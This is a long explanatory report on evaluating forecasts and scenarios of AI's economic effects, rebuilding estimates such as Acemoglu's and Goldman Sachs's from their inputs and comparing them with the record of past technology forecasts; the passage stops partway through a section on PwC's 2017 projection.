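# How to Judge One-Sidedly Optimistic Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects, and What a Complete Set of Scenarios Should Include

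## What AI growth forecasts and scenarios are, and when a set of them is one-sided

Since 2023, banks, universities, international organisations and AI companies have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen of them, all positive. They range from under one percent in total over ten years to double-digit percentage growth every year. Governments write budgets and pension plans with such a number in mind, so it matters how forecasters arrived at it and whether they considered the ways things could go badly.

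### The quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Economists usually quote real GDP, which leaves out the effect of rising prices, and "growth" on its own means the yearly percentage change in real GDP. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget projections for Congress, projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that US growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

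Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means the machines, buildings and software that people work with. If a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more bread, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the bakery is also using more capital. If the bakers instead find a better way to organise the same work around the same oven, both rise. Some AI estimates use labour productivity and others use TFP. The OECD, for example, projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, and expressed the same projection as 0.4 to 0.9 points a year of labour productivity growth.

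The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The conventional figure for the United States is 60 percent. If output rises by 10 percent while the labour share falls from 60 to 54.5 percent, workers earn about the same in total as before, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it, or waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff, so it leaves out those who have given up looking. The labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or count as unemployed, falls when people stop looking. For this reason, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) chose participation as their main measure of AI's effect on work in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed economists, AI experts,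 members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

### The no-AI baseline

Any claim that AI will "add" something compares an economy with AI to one without it. The path of the economy without AI is called the no-AI baseline. Nobody will observe this path, so forecasters have to assume it, and their assumption can change the headline figure a lot.

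The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labor force participation to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Part of that fall would happen anyway because the population is ageing. The economists expect 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues used that figure to represent a world where AI displaces few people, and attributed only the remaining 4.2 points to AI. In an adult population of about 270 million, this is roughly 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million. Attributing the whole fall to AI would have given almost 19 million.

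CBO uses the word "baseline" differently, to mean the path the budget and the economy would take if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. That path already includes productivity gains from AI. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that these gains make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI. Anyone who adds another AI gain to CBO's path therefore counts some of it twice.

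### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with a stated or implied probability or range. CBO sees roughly a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. A single miss would prove little, since the agency expects to miss one year in three. But if growth fell outside half of the agency's ranges over twenty years, the ranges were too narrow.

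A conditional forecast says what follows if some assumption holds. Strictly speaking, CBO's projections are conditional, because they aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes "under current law" (CBO 2026), and Congress may change the law. Karger and colleagues asked economists for both conditional and unconditional forecasts. The median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year over 2025–2029, all things considered, and 3.3 percent if AI progress is "rapid", which means that by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave that condition a 14 percent chance. A headline that quotes the 3.3 percent without the condition wrongly presents it as the growth economists expect. The 3.3 percent forecast can be tested only if rapid progress occurs.

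A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. It need not be the most likely way, and its authors often don't say how likely it is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Events can't refute a scenario as they can a forecast, even if 2030 looks nothing like it, because its authors never claimed it would happen.

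Readers can still object that the inputs are implausible, or that the story doesn't follow from them. They can also hold the scenario set, meaning all the scenarios published together, to a stricter standard. Anyone who publishes a set to represent the range of possible futures implies that the futures worth planning for fall within it. If the actual future falls well outside that range, the set has failed, even though no single scenario in it was wrong.

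### How far apart the estimates are

The table gives nine estimates. Bove reports CBO's figure, and the rest are in Cunningham's collection. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at MIT, and Anton Korinek, who wrote the 2024 paper with Suh, is at the University of Virginia. The Penn Wharton Budget Model is a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. GATE is a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. The figures in the last column are rough calculations.

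| Estimate | Measure | Published figure | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US TFP | at most 0.71% in total over 10 years | 0.07 points |
| CBO (2026) | US output | 1% higher in 2036 | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US GDP | 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 points |
| IMF (2025) | European productivity | about 1% in total over 5 years | 0.2 points |
| European Central Bank (2025) | Euro-area TFP | 2.9% in total over 10 years | 0.3 points |
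| OECD (2024) | US TFP | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US labour productivity | just under 1.5 points a year for 10 years | 1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Output | growth of about 18% a year | 16 points |
| Epoch AI, GATE (2025) | World output | growth of 30% a year by 2035 | 27 points |

CBO's 1 percent equals about half a year of ordinary growth, spread over a decade. An economy that grew by 18 percent a year would be about five times as large after ten years.

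It's easy to compare growth forecasts in mismatched units. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) calls the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts 25-fold, but that figure comes from dividing 18 percent a year by 0.71 percent over ten years. Per year, the gap is more than 200-fold, and the forecasts still measure different things, since one is for total factor productivity (TFP) and the other is for GDP.

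The rows also differ in kind, which I'd-say-so readers of the headline tend to miss.

The first seven entries in the table are estimates of what AI will probably do. The last two are model runs in which machines take over all or nearly all work. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. People's actual expectations are therefore closer together than the figures in the table. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, all four groups had median forecasts of between 2.4 and 2.5 percent for growth up to 2030.

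Researchers disagree about why the published forecasts diverge. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the differences mainly to beliefs about the technology. They say AI researchers expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't, and that the low estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's generation, which are now well out of date. Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. Both findings could hold, because O'Neill and colleagues compare papers that assume different levels of AI capability, whereas Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same description of the AI and still got different answers.

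The data don't yet show whether low or high estimates of AI's effect on growth are right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. That is consistent with both a low estimate and a high one in which most of the growth comes later.

### A test for uniform optimism

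A forecast or scenario set is uniformly optimistic about an outcome if that outcome is at or above the no-AI baseline in every case shown. The outcome always needs naming, since a set can be uniformly optimistic about output and gloomy about wages. The test takes a few minutes:

1. List the outcomes to which the authors attach numbers, such as GDP, wages, employment and the labour share.
2. For each scenario, mark each outcome as above or below the no-AI baseline. For something like unemployment, where more is worse, reverse the marks.
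3. See whether any mark falls below.

The first step can be the most informative. Cunningham's table lists labour share as "not discussed" for eight of the fourteen estimates, and those eight don't count as forecasts of a gain. In the second step, a wage below the baseline can still be higher than today's. If wages would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, a wage 5 percent below the baseline after five years is still about 5 percent higher than it is now.

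Some sets of scenarios openly show only gains. In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek drew three paths for US productivity. The lowest is the baseline, CBO's projection at the time of 1.5 percent growth a year. The second adds an 18 percent boost over ten years. The third adds a further percentage point of growth every year, which nearly doubles output in twenty years.

A one-sided set of scenarios is easier to misread when it includes a "pessimistic" case. The OECD's 2025 study of the G7 countries has baseline, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and in the most exposed economies, such as the United States and Britain, AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. "Pessimistic" therefore means a smaller gain, which doesn't help a finance ministry that wants to know how bad things could get.

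In other sets, output rises in every scenario while something else falls. In Korinek and Suh's run with 18 percent growth, wages fall by about 85 percent. All three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues have higher GDP and a lower labour share than the no-AI path. In the survey, economists who assume rapid progress forecast faster growth but lower labour force participation, and they expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of all wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. GDP is usually the headline figure, and someone who reads only that will take all of these forecasts for good news.

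A set of scenarios can include a line below the baseline and still be incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues plotted five published futures on one chart of world GDP per person, ranging from an intelligence explosion through modest growth to human extinction. They included nothing between modest growth and extinction, such as a recession or a lost decade.

### Why a one-sided set deserves a second look

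A uniformly optimistic set may be right. Karger and colleagues report near-universal agreement in the research literature that more capable AI tends to raise productivity, and firms have an obvious reason to adopt AI where it saves them money. A set can also be one-sided on purpose. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, all four scenarios increase the deficit, by $166 billion to $379 billion over 2027–2036. CBO chose them to show how the budget responds to worse conditions, so they don't imply that it thinks conditions can only get worse.

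Whether a scenario shows a gain or a loss may depend on the model's design. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model behind Anthropic's scenarios covers only the supply side, where AI makes production cheaper and output rises. The model has no channel through which people who lose their jobs spend less and hurt other businesses. Output can come out a little or a lot higher, but there is hardly any way for it to come out lower. Korinek and colleagues say they left this feedback out. The omission doesn't make their GDP figures wrong, but it makes the gains in all three scenarios weak evidence that a loss is unlikely.

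Forecasters who are free to consider anything allow for low growth. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist in the survey saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be below 1.2 percent a year over 2025–2029, compared with the 2.0 percent typical of official and private forecasts. Part of that risk comes from events unrelated to AI, such as trade wars. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, some economists also name social unrest, war, existential risk from AI and large numbers of people leaving work.

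The first check on a one-sided projection is the inputs to its arithmetic. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Acemoglu and the team of Aghion and Bunel used the same formula but reached very different forecasts of total factor productivity. The second check is the record of past forecasts, both hopeful and gloomy. The remaining checks cover the effects on spending, prices and tax revenue, the chance that the investment boom ends in a bust, the people and places that lose, and the unlikely but severe outcomes. A reader can then turn to what scenario planners have learned, audit the scenario sets published in 2026, and work out what a complete set would contain.

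## Rebuild the headline number from its inputs

Most estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from multiplying a few numbers. Haskel and Corrado, economists at Imperial College London and Georgetown University, call this method "task accounting". The results they cite, mostly from this method, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. A reader who finds the inputs can redo the multiplication with different values and see which inputs the result depends on.

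### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity gets cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly that activity's share of the economy times the cost saving. For AI, economists group all the affected tasks together:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 1 percent of GDP and software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with about 0.1 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.1 percent. People and money may also move between activities, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because in an efficient economy a worker or a dollar is already worth about as much in one use as in another. The formula therefore needs no information about how tasks fit together, as long as the change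 is small and the economy is efficient.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He needed four inputs:

1. **Exposed tasks: 20 percent of GDP.** Eloundou and colleagues (2023) judged which tasks a language model could speed up significantly.
2. **Share of those worth automating: 23 percent.** Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, and found that at current costs US firms would save money on only 23 percent of the relevant tasks.
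3. **Saving on labour costs: 27 percent.** This averages two studies, one of professionals doing writing tasks (40 percent) and one of customer service agents (14 percent).
4. **Labour's share of costs in exposed work: 53.5 percent.** AI saves on labour here, and not on rent or machinery.

The first two inputs give the share of GDP affected, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent. The last two give the overall cost saving, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. Multiplying these two results gives 0.66 percent. An earlier version of the paper used a labour share of 57 percent, which produces the 0.71 percent in Cunningham's collection.

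Acemoglu then lowered his estimate because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to score, and he expects smaller savings on work where success depends on context. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu's estimate for the decade is roughly 0.55 percent.

The second input looks weakest. It takes a result about image recognition, applies it to language models, and holds it fixed for ten years.

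### The same formula with other inputs

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and gets 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The table compares the inputs, using figures from an MIT Stone Center comparison. The last column, calculated for this report, starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with only this input replaced |
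|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

The replacements multiply to produce a tenfold gap, although none looks outlandish on its own. Exposure contributes the most, nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

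The exposed share is also the input on which Aghion and Bunel are easiest to challenge. Their 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated each occupation's exposure by the abilities it requires and counted the workers in highly exposed occupations. Aghion and Bunel treat this as a share of tasks, and assume that the share of GDP is similar. But an exposed job usually includes plenty of work that AI can't do. In Goldman Sachs's 2023 report, about two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, but only a quarter of work tasks did. With 25 percent in place of 60, Aghion and Bunel's total falls to about 2.9 percent over ten years.

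Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Keeping it at 23 percent means assuming that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs, and Aghion and Bunel combined that work with an estimate that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, about 80 percent would.

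To reach their average labour saving of 40 percent, they add a study of programmers to the two studies that Acemoglu used, and take a later, higher figure for customer service. Their average and Acemoglu's both mix different measures. The programmers finished a task in 56 percent less time, while the customer service agents resolved more issues per hour. A 25 percent rise in output per hour, for example, cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 20 percent.

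Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which studies one believes. That range is more informative than their central figure. The MIT Stone Center has put the formula online, where readers can try their own inputs.

### Goldman Sachs's 7 percent of world GDP

This figure is harder to rebuild. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. They judged that AI could carry out 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty (for example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building). They excluded jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States and 18 percent worldwide.

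"The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth" (Goldman Sachs, 2023) assumed that AI would replace workers whose jobs are at least half exposed to automation, who make up 7 percent of US employment. Another 63 percent would keep their jobs and become more productive, at a rate taken from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Most of the displaced 7 percent would find new work that was only slightly less productive. Together, these effects would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years.

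The same method gave 1.4 points a year for the world, which compounds to about 15 percent over ten years, twice the headline 7 percent. Hatzius and colleagues don't explain how they got from one figure to the other. They do expect emerging economies to benefit later, which may explain part of the difference. The 7 percent is also a one-off rise in the level of GDP, not growth of 7 percent every year.

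**Adoption.** The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, and Hatzius and colleagues don't say when that will be. They based the threshold on the electric motor and the personal computer, whose productivity booms began about twenty years after the technology appeared. If the gains took twenty years instead of ten, the yearly boost would be half as large, and over thirty years it would be a third as large. Goldman Sachs considered all this too uncertain to include in its baseline forecast. Its later article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, kept the estimate that AI could automate about a quarter of tasks in advanced economies but put the boost to US growth at only 0.4 points by 2034, much less than the earlier estimate of potential growth, which had no start date.

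Hatzius and colleagues tested how the gain changes with the number of people AI displaces. It falls to 1.2 points a year with no displacement and rises to 2.4 with much more. Job losses raise the estimate because the people who lose their jobs go on to produce something else.

How much AI raises GDP depends partly on whether the workers it displaces find new jobs. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and AI takes over the work of seven of them. The remaining 93 workers still produce 100 units, so labour productivity has risen by 7.5 percent while GDP hasn't changed. If all seven find jobs that are 90 percent as productive, GDP rises by 6.3 percent. If half of them do, it rises by about 3 percent. If none do, GDP doesn't rise, and it could fall if people cut their spending.

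Hatzius and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether displaced workers find new jobs. One finding is that 60 percent of today's workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Another is that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new work for them. They also accept that AI could reduce demand for labour in the near term. Yet their range of 0.3 to 3.0 points includes no case in which displaced workers stay out of work.

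### Inputs that newer evidence has changed

The exposure estimates from 2023 are the most out of date, because they describe chatbots that answered one request at a time. AI agents now carry out long tasks, especially in software, so 20 percent looks low as a guide to what AI can do over a decade. There is no widely accepted replacement yet.

Evidence on the saving per task is more mixed. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) is a running review of the studies. Three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers found that those using an AI tool completed 26 percent more code changes, which is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent. In a much smaller trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on code they knew well when they used early-2025 AI tools, but afterwards believed that AI had sped them up by 20 percent. This is a reason to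 be cautious about any estimate based on workers' own reports.

Data on actual use suggest far larger savings. Anthropic's Economic Index, based on conversations with its model Claude, implies 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) gives two reasons for the gap with Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic's data show people finishing tasks 9 to 12 times faster, against 1.2 to 1.6 times in Acemoglu's sources, and Anthropic doesn't exclude tasks that would be unprofitable to automate. People probably bring Claude the tasks it does well, so these speedups may not hold for the rest of their work. Savings also can't exceed 100 percent, so even if AI did the affected tasks for free, Acemoglu's total would rise less than fourfold, to about 2.5 percent. A higher estimate would have to assume that AI affects a larger share of tasks.

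Firms have adopted AI quickly. Imas cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which about 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

These results expose an assumption missing from the four inputs, which is that time saved on a task becomes extra output. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, points out that workers may idle or do less valuable work in the time they save, and may have to check or fix what AI produces. Imas adds that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings.

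On balance, recent evidence makes the lowest estimates, such as Acemoglu's, look too low, without showing that any particular higher one is right. A survey of nearly 750 US finance chiefs implies that AI raised labour productivity by 0.4 to 0.8 percent in 2025 alone, depending on the sector, and the respondents expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. If they are right, the gains from those two years would roughly match Acemoglu's total for ten, even after converting labour productivity to TFP. Official data also show US productivity growing by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and Imas now sees signs of AI in those numbers. This is weaker evidence than the firm surveys, because many other things affect productivity from year to year.

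### What the formula leaves out

**New products.** The formula counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply but leaves out the value of new products. Imas describes a study by Reimers and Waldfogel of book publishing, where new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but they estimate that readers could eventually get 25 to 50 percent more value from the market because they have more books to choose from. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but sets aside the channels that matter most. This criticism fairly applies to how people use the 0.66 percent figure, which is an estimate for one channel.

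If AI speeds up the discovery of ideas as well as making production cheaper, it could permanently raise the growth rate, not just the level of output. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason. The size of this effect is very uncertain. In the Anthropic scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical work.

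Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and can be far off for large ones. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that allowing for the knock-on effects of a shortage in a critical input almost triples the estimated damage that the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. Oil was a small share of costs but was hard to replace.

Where tasks depend on one another in this way, the formula overstates large gains and understates large losses. Cheap legal drafting doesn't help much if the courts are still slow. A failure in a system that everyone relies on can stop work far beyond that system. The error is small for moderate gains. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, and the exact answer is 2.9 percent. But the formula is unreliable for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

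Welfare, meaning how well off people are, can change without a matching change in GDP. In a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, the workload of reading scans fell by 44 percent and doctors found 29 percent more cancers. The formula would include the saved labour but not the value of earlier diagnosis to patients. Free tools that people use at home also raise welfare while barely changing GDP.

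GDP can also overstate gains in welfare. Acemoglu considers "bad tasks," new activities that make money but leave society worse off, such as online manipulation. GDP includes the revenue but doesn't subtract the damage. When AI-written scams lead firms to buy more security software, GDP rises even though society is no better off than before the scams.

To illustrate how large the effects of bad tasks could be, Acemoglu used a social media experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). Students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, but many would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. In Acemoglu's illustrative calculation, bad tasks of this kind could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. That GDP increase is larger than the one he expects from AI's ordinary productivity gains, and it would appear as a benefit in a growth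 forecast.

### When the model fixes the sign

Every input in Acemoglu's formula is zero or more, because a share of tasks can't be negative and firms adopt AI only where they expect to save money. The product of these inputs therefore can't be negative. Researchers can use the formula to estimate how large the gain will be, but not to find out whether there will be one.

Converting that gain into higher GDP requires two further assumptions. The first is full employment, meaning that everyone whose work AI takes over moves promptly to other useful work. The second is sufficient demand, meaning that customers buy everything the economy can now produce. Both assumptions are common in models of long-run growth and have been reasonable over several decades. They are less safe over five or ten years, because displaced workers may take a long time to find new jobs and spend less in the meantime.

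A positive result from such a model is still useful for estimating how much AI could add once the economy has adjusted. As with the Anthropic scenarios, though, it is weak evidence against a loss during the adjustment, and ten more estimates with the same structure wouldn't strengthen it. To test whether the effect is positive or negative, a modeller has to include at least one way output could fall, then check whether realistic inputs make it fall.

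### Assumptions to find in any report

- **The unit and the dates.** Is the figure for TFP, labour productivity or GDP? Is it a yearly rate or a total, and in which year does the period start?
- **What "exposed" means.** Did the authors count jobs or tasks, and for which generation of AI?
- **Adoption.** What share of exposed work will firms hand to AI, how quickly, and at what cost?
- **The saving per task.** Does it come from trials, usage data or workers' own estimates, and does all the time saved become output?
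- **Displaced workers.** How many find new work, after how long, and how productive are they in it?
- **Demand.** Can spending fall short of what the economy is able to produce?
- **Omitted effects.** Which of new products, faster research and harm did the authors leave at zero?
- **The sign.** Could any plausible set of inputs have produced a loss?

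## Compare the projection with the record of past forecasts

A projection can use sensible inputs and still be wrong, because forecasters and their readers tend to overlook the same things. The record of similar forecasts gives some idea of how large the error could be. Any projection of AI-led growth contains three claims: AI will be able to do certain work, firms will use it by a certain date, and output will rise by a certain amount as a result. Forecasters have tended to be least accurate about the rise in output.

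### How technology forecasts have scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. About 45 percent of the innovations received an average grade of "Okay" or better. The experts gave high marks to the use of computers throughout business and to satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their lowest marks to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

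Whether 45 percent is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant that at least 90 of the 100 would come true. His main evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those a probability of anywhere from 17 to 83 percent, so they must have thought the first list was more likely. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. People are also overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions, but they are still right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

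Accuracy differed widely from the average in some fields. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, while in other fields the figure was below about 50 percent. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone extending past trends in 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. An AI growth projection covers both kinds of field, since it starts with a forecast about computing and ends with one about hospitals, law firms and building sites.

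*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared a larger and more varied collection of forecasts with what happened. Experts were best at predicting whether something would occur, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes a follow-up study that increased the number of checked forecasts from 310 to 1,055. Trend-based forecasts again did best on timing, but the researchers couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

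Those studies covered only technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) also covered the economy, population, energy and the environment, and included only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Limits to Growth*, and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if it came true within 30 percent of its time span on either side of the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

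On that test, 47 of 128 technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 17 of 91 economic forecasts, the lowest rate of any subject. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, the highest rate among methods with a reasonable sample, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so their low rate is weak evidence about experts in general. The economic forecasts also relied mostly on scenarios and models, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the method caused their low success rate.

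Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess is weaker than it looks. She estimates that such a guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, but expert opinion scored below that. Her statistical test checked whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being better than guessing.

She also found that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That comparison can include only forecasts of events that eventually happened, which were 236 of the 423 she analysed. Most of the others predicted something that never happened, and those misses matter most to a reader worried about optimism.

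### Why the economic effect is hardest to predict

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) studied predictions Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical expertise helped little, if at all.

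An invention's effect depends on more than whether it works. The invention also has to cost little enough, suit the way people already do things, and be something they want. Kay gives the example of automated grocery stores, which Kahn and Wiener expected. By 1998 they were technically feasible, but shoppers didn't want them, so a forecaster who looked only at the engineering would have wrongly predicted their adoption.

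The scores above also deserve some caution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in the record of past forecasts and concluded that it offers few. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say what would have counted. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a 50 percent success rate could mean good judgement or severe overconfidence. There is usually no baseline to compare the results with, so a forecaster who sticks to easy questions will look skilled. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but finds its random-guess benchmark unconvincing.

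Other researchers have found long-range forecasts to be more accurate. Kott, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, judged forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 to be quite accurate overall. So the record doesn't support a rule such as "long-range forecasts are wrong four times out of five". It gives better support for placing less confidence in forecasts of a technology's economic effects than in forecasts of the technology itself.

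### Too little for AI, too much for climate technology

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due. The table shows the errors on AI alongside those on climate technology. It gives the probability forecasters assigned to what happened for the AI questions, and their median forecast for the climate technology questions.

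| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
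| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The four AI results probably share a cause, the faster-than-expected improvement of language models, so they count as fewer than four independent mistakes. Still, these forecasters were careful and had good records, and they were much too cautious about AI. That is a reason not to dismiss a growth projection just because it assumes very capable AI.

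The experts' forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic and less accurate than the superforecasters'. Both technologies in the table need plants, power and paying customers, and both progressed more slowly than enthusiasts hoped. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, forecasters expected too little of computing and too much of heavy equipment. AI's effect on growth will depend partly on both computing and heavy equipment.

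The tournament gives no reason to think that people who foresaw AI's progress are also better at predicting its consequences. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks to humanity. The institute didn't test whether the same is true for economic growth, but a good record of forecasting benchmarks is not the same as a good record of forecasting GDP.

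Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend. A reader with several growth projections should therefore prefer their median to any one of them. This helps only to the extent that the forecasters make different mistakes. If they all assume that displaced workers quickly find new jobs, taking the median won't remove the effect of that assumption.

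### AI growth forecasts that are nearly due

Consultants published large estimates of AI's effect on growth well before ChatGPT, and most of the time they allowed has now passed.

PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) projected that AI would raise world GDP by up to 14 percent in 2030, and North American GDP by 14.5 percent. Spread evenly over thirteen years, the North American figure comes to about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. PwC expected the North American boost to be strongest in the early years, so by the end of 2026 AI should have raised output there by at least 10 percent.

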